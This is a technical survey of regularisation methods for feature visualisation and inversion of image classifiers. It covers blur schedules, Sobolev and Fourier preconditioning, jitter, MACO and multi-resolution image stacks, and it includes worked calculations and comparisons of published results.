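With σ = 1, this limit is about 12.5 times the height of one step for the coarser stripes (ω = π/8) and 0.007 times for the finest (ω = π). The table gives the limit for other blur widths in the same units.

| Blur width | Wave repeats every 64 pixels | 16 pixels | 4 pixels | 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2.5 | 33 | 1.6 | 0.0004 | practically 0 |
| σ = 1 | 207 | 12.5 | 0.41 | 0.007 |
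| σ = 0.78 | 341 | 21 | 0.89 | 0.05 |

A penalty can produce exactly the same limits. If g is the gradient for this wave, then s = εg. Subtracting a penalty of ½wu² from the objective changes the gradient to g − wu, which is zero when u = g/w. Setting this equal to the limit above gives

w = (exp(σ²ω²/2) − 1)/ε.

*Feature Visualization* describes blurring as a squared penalty on each frequency, and this formula gives the weights. When σω is small, the weight is close to σ²ω²/(2ε), so it grows with ω², as the weight of the quadratic TV penalty does. At high frequencies, blurring penalises the image far more heavily than quadratic TV does. With σ = 1, blurring penalises stripes that alternate at every pixel about 1,700 times as heavily as stripes that repeat every 16 pixels, compared with 26 times for quadratic TV.

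With blurring, the step size is in the denominator of the equivalent penalty, so doubling it halves the penalty and the program settles on a rougher image. Anyone who copies a blur width from another program should therefore copy its step size and blur interval too. Changing the step size doesn't change the best image when the program uses a TV term instead.

### When the formula holds

Only the limits in the table require a constant gradient. The equivalence with a penalty also holds when the gradient changes with the image, because wherever the procedure converges, the gradient at that image must balance the blur in the same way. But the equivalence requires a fixed blur width and step size, steps proportional to the gradient, and a blur after every step. The derivation also ignores the image's borders and other operations, such as clipping or random shifts. If the blur narrows during the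 run, the equivalent penalty weakens, so no single penalty describes the whole run.

At ω = 0, G is 1 and the limit is infinite, so blurring does not restrain the image's average brightness or colour. Neither does TV, and in both cases the remedy is a separate limit on pixel values. Yosinski and colleagues' preferred setting includes a decay of 0.01 per cent per step, which removes only about 5 per cent of a constant colour over 500 steps.

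The blur interval matters more for fine detail than the rule about repeated blurs suggests. If a program blurs with σ = 1 every four steps, the 16-pixel stripes settle between 50 and 54 steps high. Blurring with σ = 0.5 at every step would give nearly the same result, about 51. But with the four-step interval, the finest stripes are only 0.03 steps high just after each blur and grow back to 4 steps before the next one. The last operation before saving the picture should therefore be a blur. Even with that final blur, the network computes its gradients for most of the run from images that contain the fine pattern.

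Software usually samples the bell curve at whole pixels, which introduces another discrepancy because a narrow curve has almost no weight even one pixel from its centre. At σ = 0.3, the formula predicts that a blur will remove 36 per cent of the finest stripes, but the sampled filter removes only about 2 per cent. For σ of 1 or more, the two agree well except at the finest frequencies, where the sampled filter leaves about twice as much as the formula predicts.

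### Blur as a term in the objective

Lucid, the software library that accompanies *Feature Visualization*, includes the blur in the objective as a term equal to half the squared difference between the image and a blurred copy. The program treats the copy as fixed when it computes the gradient, so the term's gradient is the image minus the copy. An ordinary gradient step on this term therefore moves the image part of the way towards the copy, or all the way if the term's coefficient times the step size is 1.

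The program blurs the old image and adds the new gradient unblurred, so the finest stripes settle at about one full step, instead of the 0.007 of a step they would reach if it blurred after each step. With σ = 1, this term penalises them only 13 times as heavily as the 16-pixel stripes, a smaller ratio than even quadratic TV gives.

The coefficient is also hard to interpret in practice. *Feature Visualization* optimises its pictures with Adam, which rescales each variable's step according to its recent gradients, so a coefficient no longer corresponds to a fixed fraction of a blur.

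### Øygard's schedule

A fixed blur width forces a compromise, because a wide blur erases detail and a narrow one leaves noise. Audun Øygard's *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016) avoids this by starting with a wide blur and gradually narrowing it during optimisation, which Øygard says is meant to produce natural-looking images. Øygard also describes blurring between iterations as equivalent to a smoothness prior.

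*Feature Visualization* mistakenly credits Øygard with "gradient blurring". Øygard's released code adds the gradient to the image, clips the pixel values to the valid range, and then blurs the image itself. This matches Øygard's description of blurring between iterations, and Øygard says the earlier class pictures used much the same technique. The difference matters because blurring only the gradient slows the growth of fine patterns without limiting them.

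Øygard published the code as *DeepDraw*, which builds on Google's DeepDream program and on modifications by Kyle McDonald. Part of the code uses GoogLeNet to draw two classes side by side in one picture. The image starts as faint noise on a light grey background, and each gradient step changes a 224 by 224 crop near the place assigned to one of the classes. Each round takes one step for each class and blurs the crop after each step. The blur width falls evenly over each stage.

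| Stage | Image side | Rounds | Blur width σ | Average change per step | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 pixels | 190 | 2.5 to 0.78 | 6 grey levels | final class score |
| 2 | 420 pixels | 150 | 0.94 to 0.78 | 6 grey levels | final class score |
| 3 | 504 pixels | 150 | 0.94 to 0.44 | 3 grey levels | later auxiliary classifier |
| 4 | 504 pixels | 10 | 0.44 to 0.30 | 3 grey levels | earlier auxiliary classifier |

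At the start of the first stage, the blur removes almost everything except broad patches of colour. With σ = 2.5, a wave that repeats every 64 pixels can grow to 33 times what one gradient step adds, but one that repeats every 4 pixels can't grow at all. As σ falls to 0.78, finer shapes can survive. The blurs also accumulate, so a thin line that appears halfway through this stage goes through a combined blur at least 12 pixels wide before the stage ends. It stays sharp only if the gradient keeps adding it back.

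The program then enlarges the picture by a factor of 1.2. The blur width rises by the same factor, from 0.78 to 0.94, so the blur removes the same detail relative to the picture as before. The width then falls back to 0.78, which allows finer detail relative to the picture than the first stage did.

In the third stage, after another enlargement, the target changes from the final output to an auxiliary classifier. GoogLeNet has two of these, attached to intermediate layers to help training. Layers nearer the input respond to smaller regions, so this stage probably adds texture more than it rearranges the picture. The steps are also half as large, which strengthens the blur relative to the gradient.

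The final stage barely smooths the image. By its end, each blur removes only about 2 per cent of the finest stripes, so the main protection against static is that the stage lasts just ten rounds.

Øygard's code also avoids the units problem that makes a TV coefficient hard to set. It divides the gradient by its average size, so the balance between gradient and blur stays the same even if an output's gradients are 100 times larger.

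### Why the order matters

The gradient depends on what is already in the image. Once a soft, bird-shaped patch has formed, adding feathers inside it will probably raise the "bird" score more than adding them elsewhere. Without that patch, small copies of a beak or an eye can raise the score almost anywhere. A wide blur at the start rules out these small copies, so the program can improve only the overall arrangement.

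If σ falls too early, fragments appear before the layout has formed, and the remaining blurs are too weak to clear them. At σ = 0.78, one blur removes less than 5 per cent of a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, and gradient updates can easily restore that. Removing the fragments would require another period of wide blurring, which would also erase any good detail.

If σ falls too late, the final image is soft because its details had too few steps to form. This is the easier mistake to correct, since the run can continue from the same image with a narrower blur. These predictions follow from the arithmetic and how gradient ascent works. A fair test would compare several schedules on the same outputs, with the same total number of steps and the same final blur width.

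A later blog tutorial, *Image Generation with Classification Models I*, uses a blur schedule that fits the same reasoning. For InceptionV3, a successor to GoogLeNet, its program blurs the image after each of the first 75 steps and then takes 25 steps without blurring, so that a general shape can form before the details. The picture for "ant" was more realistic with the blur than without it, although the class score fluctuated more during the run. Many of the pictures were dim because small spikes of extreme brightness remained after blurring.

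### What the schedule produced

*Drawing with GoogLeNet* (2015) shows Øygard's mixed pictures, including a gibbon in clothes and a gorilla that seems to play a French horn. Øygard says that mixing two animals usually failed and that these pictures are the best of a number of attempts, so they do not indicate how often the method works.

In *Peeking inside Convnets*, Øygard applied the narrowing blur to single units in the fifth and last convolutional layer of VGG-S. Many of the pictures were easy to recognise, such as a dog's head, a coastline, or a brass instrument. For one unit, the photographs that activated it most strongly showed whole dogs, while the optimised picture showed mainly the pattern on the muzzle. About 50 of the 512 units seemed to respond to dogs, and only one clearly responded to cats.

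Human faces came out as flesh-coloured blobs. Øygard suggests that the network may not have learned the details of faces, but also that the blobs may be an artefact of the method. The second explanation is plausible because blurring can remove features as small as eyes and mouths, so we cannot distinguish between the two from the picture alone. Another unit's picture was unreadable until Øygard looked at the photographs that activated the unit and found out-of-focus backgrounds. For such a unit, softness in an optimised picture could come from the network, the prior, or both.

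The same technique worked less well on deeper networks. Pictures for VGG-16 were much harder to interpret, and those for GoogLeNet's hidden units were detailed but unreal, with random material near the edges. Øygard tentatively suggests that each layer discards details such as pose, so optimising an image through many layers means filling in more of them, and the choices may not fit together. The blog tutorial used the same schedule for two networks and found a similar difference. GoogLeNet, with 22 layers, gave more coherent pictures of familiar objects than InceptionV3, with 48. These comparisons show that a schedule tuned on one network may work less well on another, but they don't show that depth is the cause, because the networks also differed in architecture.

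### Enlarging in stages

The tutorial's program also enlarges the image in stages, a technique that Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced with DeepDream. In one version, the image grows from 299 to 340 and then 390 pixels, with 100 steps at each size. The requested blur width falls from 2.4 to 0.8 in the first stage and from 1.5 to 0.4 in each of the other two.

However, the code always uses a filter three pixels wide, whose standard deviation can't exceed 0.82 pixels, the value for a plain average of three pixels. Setting σ = 2.4 gives an actual standard deviation of about 0.80, and setting σ = 0.8 gives about 0.69. The blur is therefore almost constant during the first stage, and the stage's settings are not comparable with Øygard's, whose filter grows with σ. The filter should extend about three or four σ on each side of its centre to produce the requested blur.

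The tutorial's program also produced pale grey borders. It updated a random crop of the image at each step but blurred the whole image, so areas near the edge were often blurred without receiving a gradient update. Blurring only the updated crop, as Øygard's code already does, prevents this.

The image can also be enlarged too far. When the last stage was raised to 750 by 750 pixels, the tutorial's image for the "collie" output of a ResNet contained dog faces of very different sizes. A companion tutorial, *Feature Visualization II* (unrelated to the article by Olah and colleagues), explains that a network's filters learned their patterns at the resolution of the training images, so on a much larger image they add details that are small relative to the whole and may not fit the existing layout.

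*Feature Visualization II* also tested optimisation without blur. Its program started from a photograph and maximised the score for "junco", a small bird, but this added only noise. For the "bubble" output, combined with the activations of a hidden layer, blurring once every 5 or 10 steps produced recognisable bubbles. The two runs differ in more than the blur, but they suggest that even occasional blurring can be enough when the starting image is a photograph.

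### Blurring when the optimiser stalls

A program can also time the blurs according to how the optimisation is progressing. In a forum post, *How to avoid the patterned artifacts in image generation*, a user describes inverting a deep convolutional layer with BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective as well as its slope. Without blurring, the error stopped falling after 15 iterations, at 3.19. When the user blurred the image at each stall and let the optimiser continue, the error reached 0.53 after 994 iterations and about 150 blurs, and still seemed to be falling.

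Here blurring improved the fit as well as the appearance. The original run had stopped improving, so the extra iterations alone do not explain the gain. The blur probably helped by moving the image out of a poor local optimum. It imposed no lasting penalty, since the optimiser could restore fine detail before the next blur. This is one inversion of one image, so it is not evidence of how often blurring improves the fit.

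### Blurring while keeping edges

Gaussian blurring weakens real edges along with the noise, because a sharp edge also contains high frequencies. In 2016 Mike Tyka replaced the Gaussian blur with a bilateral filter in *Class visualization with bilateral filters*. He credited Øygard and McDonald as among the first to use blurring as a regulariser for pictures of single classes.

A bilateral filter also averages neighbouring pixels, but it gives less weight to those whose values differ a lot from the central pixel's. Suppose the weight follows a bell curve in this difference, with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels. A neighbour that differs by 5 levels keeps 97 per cent of its weight, so faint ripples average out. A neighbour across a 100-level edge keeps less than a hundred-thousandth of its weight, so the two sides hardly mix.

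The effect resembles strict total variation, which also flattens small differences and preserves large ones. The filter therefore preserves strong static as well as strong edges. A checkerboard that alternates by 100 grey levels would pass through almost unchanged, so the filter has to run often enough to remove such patterns while they are still faint. Its effect also depends on the image, so the frequency formula for Gaussian blur does not apply.

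Tyka used the bilateral filter on GoogLeNet classes such as "tarantula", "pelican" and "artichoke", but did not show the same classes with a Gaussian blur. *Feature Visualization* calls bilateral filtering a slight improvement. Bilateral filtering is most worth trying when Gaussian blurring has made an object's important outline too soft to recognise.

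## Smoothing the gradient, optimising in Fourier space, and jittering

Blurring the image after each step puts a lasting limit on fine patterns. A program can instead blur only the gradient and leave the image alone:

x ← x + ε G ∗ ∇a(x),

where G ∗ stands for a Gaussian blur. Fine patterns then grow slowly, but they have no upper limit. Suppose that the gradient is constant and σ = 1. After 1,000 steps, stripes that repeat every 16 pixels are 926 times the height that one unblurred step would give them, and stripes that alternate at every pixel are 7 times that height. If the program blurs the image instead, the coarser stripes stop at 12.5 and the finest at 0.007.

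Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, compare blurring the gradient with blurring the image by writing out every step of a run. Blurring the gradient filters each gradient once, while blurring the image filters a gradient from early in the run again at every later step.

Blurring the image works like a penalty because it changes which image is best. If the gradient is blurred instead, the objective stays the same, but the image changes more slowly in some directions, which is a form of preconditioning.

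### An example with two waves

Take an image that consists of a coarse wave of height c and a fine wave of height f, and a unit with the activation

a(c, f) = ½(c² + f²) − ¼(c⁴ + f⁴) − c²f².

The last term lowers the activation when both waves are present. The activation therefore has two equally high peaks, one with only the coarse wave (c = 1, f = 0) and one with only the fine wave (c = 0, f = 1). Negative values of c or f give mirror images of these peaks.

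Plain gradient ascent from c = 0.1 and f = 0.2, with steps of size 0.1, reaches the fine peak within about 100 steps. If we multiply the fine wave's gradient by 0.1 at every step, the coarse wave overtakes the fine one at step 10 and the run ends at the coarse peak. This rescaling doesn't move either peak, because the gradient is zero at both. Subtracting a penalty of 0.15f² from the activation, by contrast, moves the fine peak from f = 1 to f = 0.84, and once the coefficient exceeds 0.25 that point is no longer a peak.

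Without the c²f² term, the waves don't compete and the objective has a single peak at c = f = 1. Preconditioning then only delays the fine wave. In the preconditioned run from the same start, the coarse wave is at full height after 100 steps and the fine wave is at about half, but both are at full height after 1,000. Stopping at 100 steps would give a mostly coarse image, even though the objective does not favour coarse waves.

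*Feature Visualization* concludes that it is "hard to tell for sure" which of these happens in a real network. Its pictures seem to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that ordinary gradient ascent would reach the same optimum, but very slowly. With all other regularisers turned off, however, preconditioning seems to reduce high-frequency patterns, which suggests that it leads to a different optimum. This reduction is weak evidence, since a run that has not converged would show it too. A more direct test would be to continue from the finished image with plain gradient ascent. If static then spread across the picture, that would indicate that the preconditioner had only delayed it.

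### Sobolev gradients

Baust and colleagues give a general account of these methods, which starts from the meaning of "steepest". The gradient is the direction that raises the activation most for a given distance, so it depends on how one measures the distance between two images. The usual measure adds up the squared pixel changes, and by this measure a smooth change and a jagged one can be equally long. A Sobolev measure also counts the slope of the change, v:

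‖v‖² = Σ v² + γ Σ |∇v|².

Adding γ times the quadratic TV penalty to the squared length of a change to the image makes jagged changes longer relative to smooth ones. The steepest direction under this measure is the ordinary gradient with each Fourier component multiplied by 1/(1 + γq), where q is the component's weight in the penalty. Along one axis, q = 4 sin²(ω/2) for a component of frequency ω.

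The Sobolev filter removes less fine detail than a Gaussian. With γ = 0.5, it treats coarse waves like a Gaussian of width 1, and both keep 93 per cent of the amplitude of stripes that repeat every 16 pixels. But for the finest stripes, the Sobolev filter keeps a third of the amplitude, while the Gaussian keeps 0.7 per cent. In Baust and colleagues' pictures of the "king crab" class, the Sobolev filter gave crisper details.

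Their general update filters both the gradient and the image:

x ← K₁ ∗ (x + ε K₂ ∗ ∇a(x)).

If K₁ is the identity, this is preconditioning, and if K₂ is the identity, it is the image blurring of Yosinski and Øygard. Baust and colleagues treat Gaussian blurring of the image as equivalent to a penalty on the squared gradient, but this is accurate only at low spatial frequencies. The Sobolev filter is exactly equivalent: applying it to the image at every step makes the optimisation converge to the same result as the squared-gradient penalty, also called the quadratic TV penalty, with weight γq/ε.

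They compared the schemes on the crab with 160 steps and filters 11 pixels wide. Filtering the gradient alone produced only fine details, while filtering the image produced both coarse and fine details, including people holding the crab in the background. ImageNet's photographs of king crabs often show people holding them.

A larger experiment inverted one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and used a second network to classify the results. DenseNet121 recognised 44.0 per cent of the inversions of a late VGG19 layer made with a TV penalty, 43.5 per cent of those made with a Sobolev-filtered gradient, and 13.8 per cent of those made with both gradient and image filtered. For inversions of DenseNet121 classified by VGG19, the figures were 5.9, 4.5 and 10.4 per cent. Filtering both therefore scored worst in the first test and best in the second. The step size and filter were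 the same for both networks, so the result may depend more on the amount of smoothing than on its type. The experiment does support using a Sobolev-filtered gradient as a convenient substitute for TV, since the two scored about the same and the filter needs no special treatment of flat areas.

### Equalising the frequency bands

A fixed filter slows fine detail by the same factor throughout a run. Mordvintsev's Laplacian-pyramid normalisation, presented in the notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* (copy posted by izgzhen, 2018), adapts the factor to the gradient at each step. The program blurs the gradient and subtracts the blurred copy from the original, which leaves the finest band of frequencies. It repeats this on the blurred copy to get each coarser band. Then it divides each band by its typical size and adds the bands back together.

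Suppose four bands have typical sizes of 8, 4, 2 and 1, from finest to coarsest. After normalisation all four have size 1, so the finest band's share of the total falls from 53 to 25 per cent and the coarsest band's rises from 7 to 25 per cent. The README of bapoczos's *deep-dream-tensorflow* gives the aim as "smooth and colorful visuals at low cost".

The method assumes that every frequency band should contribute equally to each step. If a unit hardly depends on coarse structure, the low-frequency part of its gradient is weak, but the method enlarges it anyway. Broad shapes in the image may then come more from the normalisation than from the unit.

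### Optimising in Fourier space

*Feature Visualization* builds the preconditioner into the way the program stores the image. The program stores the heights and positions of the image's waves and computes the pixels from them:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z).

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves. The optimiser changes the list z. The list w is a fixed set of scales that fall with frequency roughly as 1/f, as amplitudes do in photographs. Any image is still possible, because a large enough entry in z can produce a wave of any height.

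Plain gradient ascent applies the scale twice, first to the gradient that reaches z and then to the change in z when it is converted back to the image. For equal gradients, a wave with 100 cycles across the picture therefore grows 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle. The published recipe uses the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels differences in gradient size, so the scale acts only once and the ratio is about 100. Early in the run, the image's amplitudes then fall as 1/f regardless of the network, so a photograph-like spectrum in the finished picture is poor evidence about the network.

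Colours need a similar correction. In photographs, a pixel's red, green and blue values mostly rise and fall together, so most of the variation is in brightness. Olah and his co-authors measured these correlations in the training photographs and factored them with a Cholesky decomposition to define three uncorrelated colour variables. Equal steps in these variables change brightness more than they change hue.

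The recipe runs for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step, the program transforms the image before the network receives it:

- it pads the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges;
- shifts it randomly by up to 16 pixels;
- rescales it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05;
- rotates it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5;
- shifts it again by up to 8 pixels;
- and crops off the padding.

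*Feature Visualization* reports that preconditioned pictures looked much better and developed faster, while admitting that differences in settings make a fair comparison hard.

The parameterisation remains in use. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) applies it to visualise a hidden class that a classifier has absorbed into a known one, and makes the steepness of the scales adjustable.

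### Jitter and other random transformations

Jitter shifts the image randomly by a few pixels before each step. Mahendran and Vedaldi took the idea from Google Research's *Inceptionism*, the 2015 post that introduced DeepDream, and wrote it as a change to the objective. The program minimises the average loss over all shifts τ,

E_τ[ ℓ(Φ(shift(x, τ)), Φ₀) ],

and estimates that average by drawing one new shift per step.

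The 2 by 2 filter with stride 2 from the discussion of checkerboards shows why jittering works. Without jitter, three pixels in every block have a gradient of 1 and the fourth has −1, always in the same place. If the program randomly shifts the image by 0 or 1 pixel in each direction, the −1 falls on each pixel a quarter of the time, so every pixel has an average gradient of 0.5 and the pattern from the stride disappears. After 100 steps of size 0.01, neighbouring pixels typically differ by about 0.14 due to chance, compared with up to 2 without jitter.

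Mahendran and Vedaldi set the amount of jitter, T, to a quarter of the layer's stride. The stride is the distance in pixels between the image regions that neighbouring units respond to. The horizontal and vertical shifts are each a random whole number of pixels from 0 to T − 1.

| Stride of the layer | Example in AlexNet | T | Possible shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | first convolution | 1 | none |
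| 8 pixels | second convolution | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 16 pixels | third to fifth convolutions | 4 | 0 to 3 |
| 32 pixels | last pooling layer and beyond | 8 | 0 to 7 |

They do not derive the rule, but its effect is easy to calculate. Averaging over eight neighbouring positions completely cancels patterns that repeat every 2, 4 or 8 pixels. It leaves 64 per cent of a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels and 90 per cent of one that repeats every 32. For the deepest layers, the rule therefore removes the early layers' grid patterns and mostly keeps the deep layer's own. Larger shifts would remove more, but in inversion they would also require an image to produce the same code in noticeably different positions, which blurs the information about where things are.

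Activation maximisation has no fixed code to match, so larger shifts do less harm. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels and then by up to 8 more. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter gave larger and crisper structures for AlexNet's "tree frog" output. In inversion, they turned jitter off after 300 steps and ran 50 more at a tenth of the learning rate, which slightly reduced the error. They did not do this for activation maximisation, where final steps without jitter could bring back the grid patterns.

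Rotation and rescaling also suppress fine detail by averaging neighbouring pixels, because the new pixels usually fall between the old ones. In a one-pixel checkerboard, for example, a new pixel halfway between two adjacent squares becomes grey. These transformations therefore act partly as a blur on the network's input, but they don't change the stored image.

None of these methods removes a fine pattern that excites the unit wherever it appears in the image. The only assumption behind jitter is that a real feature still excites the unit after a small shift, so jitter gives no reason to call such a pattern an artefact.

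### Fixing the spectrum with MACO

Preconditioning slows the build-up of fine detail, but pictures optimised against some recent networks still end up with a lot of it. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues used the Fourier method to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer (ViT). On average, the pictures had much more power at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. The method did not have this effect with VGG or the much older LeNet.

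Their remedy, MACO, turns the slow-down into a hard constraint. Each wave in an image has a magnitude r, which is its height, and a phase φ, which sets where its crests fall. MACO measures the average magnitude of every wave over the ImageNet photographs, fixes r at those values, and optimises only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)), maximise a(x) over φ.

This halves the number of variables and removes the penalty, along with its weight λ. It also prevents contrast from growing, because the magnitudes determine the image's overall contrast. Fel and colleagues justify the choice with experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from the phases. The phases also determine whether the waves line up to form an edge.

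At each of 256 steps, the network receives a random crop, covering a quarter of the image on average, with a little random noise added. The program also averages the size of the pixel gradients over the run to make a transparency mask, which hides the areas that the optimisation hardly touched. The mask is useful because the constraint prevents a plain background. A small object on a blank wall has less fine detail than the average photograph, so MACO has to add detail outside the object.

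To compare methods, Fel and colleagues made pictures for 500 classes on three networks and scored them in three ways. The first score is the distance from the picture to the nearest photographs of its class, measured in the network's own layers. The second is FID, a standard measure of the difference between sets of generated images and photographs. The third is the accuracy of six other classifiers on the pictures, which the table reports as an average.

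| Network | Distance from photographs, MACO / Fourier | FID, MACO / Fourier | Accuracy of other classifiers, MACO / Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 / 1,815 | 231 / 250 | 81% / 40% |
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 | 242 / 258 | 64% / 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 / 1,837 | 313 / 318 | 91% / 38% |

MACO did better on every measure, and 174 people predicted the networks' responses more accurately with its pictures than with the Fourier ones. The accuracy of other classifiers is the most persuasive score, because distance and FID improve when images resemble photographs, and MACO takes its spectrum from photographs.

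In an ablation on FlexiViT, MACO without crops, noise or mask had an FID of 324.5 and an activation of 11.7. The Fourier method without its transformations had a slightly better FID of 312.5 and an activation of 12.4. So fixing the spectrum alone reduces activation only slightly, but it doesn't improve FID. Adding crops and noise does improve it, lowering MACO's FID to about 210, but also lowers the activation to about 5. Because the benchmark compares two whole methods, we can't credit the difference between them to the fixed spectrum alone.

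Later results are less favourable. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found highly repetitive patterns in both MACO and Fourier pictures when they tested them against their own photograph-based method. When each network classified the pictures made from it, ResNet50 put only 29 per cent of its MACO pictures and 21 per cent of its Fourier pictures in the intended class. MACO scored higher than Fourier on four of the five networks, but on DenseNet121 it scored 9 per cent to Fourier's 16. Lower resolution may partly explain these results, since *VITAL* used images of 224 by 224 pixels and Fel and colleagues used 512 by 512. MACO's crops may also encourage repetition, because an image scores well on random crops if every region contains a copy of the pattern.

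*Feature Accentuation* (2024) started from a photograph instead of noise and fixed the magnitudes to that photograph's. The pictures were slightly noisier and had less contrast than Fourier ones, and the paper suggests that MACO is "over-constrained" for this use. Fel and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that MACO pictures cannot depart from the spectrum of photographs, though they may need to in order to show a network's dependence on some odd feature. MACO is still a common choice for deep networks. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, uses it to visualise the neurons behind a classifier's decision.

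### Building an image from many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, store the image as a stack of smaller images, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224. The program enlarges every component P to full size, adds them up, and squeezes the total into the valid range:

x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ resize(P) ).

It optimises all the components at once. The target is usually a caption, and the objective is how well the image matches it, as measured by CLIP, a family of networks that encode images and text in a shared space. A run takes only 100 steps. Each step averages over 32 copies of the image with random noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels, and the main experiments combine three CLIP models.

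Optimising the pixels directly gave the usual adversarial noise. Adding shifts, noise and extra models produced some structure, but only the full method with all resolutions produced coherent pictures of volcanoes and city streets. Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why the full method works so well.

This is partly because the stack is a preconditioner. Each number in a coarse component controls a large block of pixels, so its gradient adds up over the block and it changes quickly. Nearly all the components can also represent coarse waves, while only the highest-resolution one can represent the finest wave. If the gradient is equally strong at all frequencies, these effects together make a wave with k cycles grow at a rate roughly proportional to 1/k, so its power falls as 1/k². Fort and Whitaker found this spectrum in a finished image and took it as a sign that the method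 leads to natural images. But by this calculation, the stack would produce much the same spectrum from a gradient of pure noise.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) use the method to study Gemma 3, a model that takes in both images and text. They record the model's internal representation of a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer and optimise an image until its representation at that layer points in the same direction. The images are 448 by 448 pixels, with component resolutions spaced 20 pixels apart down to 8 by 8, and a run takes 600 steps. A further prior weights the centre of the image more heavily at first and gradually spreads that weight outwards, which favours a single central object.

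They then asked GPT-5 what each picture showed, with a hint such as "what animal". Even at layer 1, it recognised more than half of the animals and about 70 per cent of the seasons, where guessing among the four would succeed about a quarter of the time. Without hints, only the animals were reliably recognisable. GPT-5 had no part in the optimisation, so its successes are good evidence that the layer links the word to the thing's appearance. Failures are harder to interpret, because Wybitul and colleagues warn that the regularisation may sometimes be too restrictive and hide a link that other kinds of image would reveal.

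### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it assumes about images | When to prefer it to TV or image blur |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred or Sobolev gradient | Coarse shapes should form before fine detail | The unit may respond to fine texture that a penalty would erase |
| Laplacian-pyramid normalisation | Every frequency band deserves an equal share of each step | Fine detail swamps the gradient and a quick picture is enough |
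| Fourier parameterisation | Amplitudes fall roughly as 1/f, and colours vary together as in photographs | The network is of the GoogLeNet or VGG generation and the run starts from noise |
| Jitter, rotation, rescaling | A real feature survives a small shift or turn | Patterns follow the pixel grid; combine it with any other method |
| MACO | Every image has exactly the average photograph's spectrum | Fine noise gets past the Fourier method, as in transformers |
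| Many resolutions | Images have structure at every scale, with more power at coarse ones | The target is a caption or concept and the whole scene matters |

Unlike the preconditioners, TV and image blur don't lose their effect as the run continues, so they suit long runs. A TV penalty also suits comparisons between units, because its strength is a single number in the objective, whereas the prior imposed by a preconditioner depends on the number of steps. Saving the image at, say, 500, 2,500 and 10,000 steps shows whether static keeps building up. If it does, a small TV term or an occasional blur will hold it down.

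MACO is a poor choice for a unit that responds to blank sky, out-of-focus backgrounds or line drawings, since it can't produce an image with so little fine detail. A TV or blur prior can, but it would have made the picture smooth anyway. The Fourier method with jitter is a better first attempt because it allows a smooth image without requiring one.

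## How strong to make the prior, layer by layer

In their first paper on inversion, Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how much a smoothness prior worsens the fit at each depth of a network. They inverted the codes of 100 ImageNet photographs from outside the training set at all 20 stages of an AlexNet copy, counting every pooling and normalisation step as a stage. They did this with TV weights of 0.5, 5 and 50, keeping β at 2 and the range penalty fixed.

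They give the error as a share of the average distance between the codes of two different photographs. At an error of 10 per cent, the optimised image's code is a tenth as far from the target code as an unrelated photograph's code typically is.

| Layer | Error at weight 0.5 | Weight 5 | Weight 50 | Weight they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% | 0.5 |
| Second convolution | 12.4% | 20.0% | 39.7% | 0.5 |
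| Third convolution | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% | 5 |
| Fourth convolution | 14.9% | 13.3% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Fifth convolution | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% | 50 |
| First fully connected layer | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 50 |
| Second fully connected layer | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 50 |
| Last layer | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 50 |

At the first convolution, the error doubles with each tenfold increase in the prior's weight. At the last layer, a hundredfold increase raises the error by only 3.2 percentage points. In between, a moderate prior often doesn't increase the error, and at six of the 20 stages the error was lower with a weight of 5 than with 0.5.

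Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the weight for each layer by looking at the pictures as well as the error, because the method "should yield images that are visually meaningful". The error alone would be a poor guide, since their weakly regularised inversions of deep layers matched the codes very accurately but did not look natural. But judging by eye can increase the error considerably, as at the fifth convolution, where they accepted 25.7 per cent when a weight of 5 would have given 15.4.

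An image can also look good without being close to the original photograph. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) compares several recent inversion methods, of which FeatInv scored best on every network on a measure of image quality that doesn't use the original. On two measures that do, FeatInv's images were roughly twice as far from the original as those from the paper's own method.

### Weights for each layer in the follow-up paper

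In their second paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi set the prior's strength through C, the weight of the objective, so a larger C makes the prior weaker.

| C | AlexNet and VGG-M | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | up to the third convolution | up to the last convolution of the fourth block |
| 100 | fourth convolution | first convolution of the fifth block |
| 20 | fifth convolution | rest of the fifth block's convolutions |
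| 1 | everything deeper | everything deeper |

The relative strength of the prior therefore rises 300-fold with depth. Their scaling gives a typical photograph a smoothness penalty and a range penalty of about 1 each. A blank image in the dataset's average colour incurs neither penalty, but its relative error is about 1 if the layer responds weakly to it. With C = 1, the photograph's total is about 2 and the blank image's is about 1, so the program should produce something softer or paler than a photograph. With C = 300, the blank image's total is about 300, and the program will add any detail that noticeably improves the match. By this rough estimate, the prior at C = 1 is already close to the strongest that is useful.

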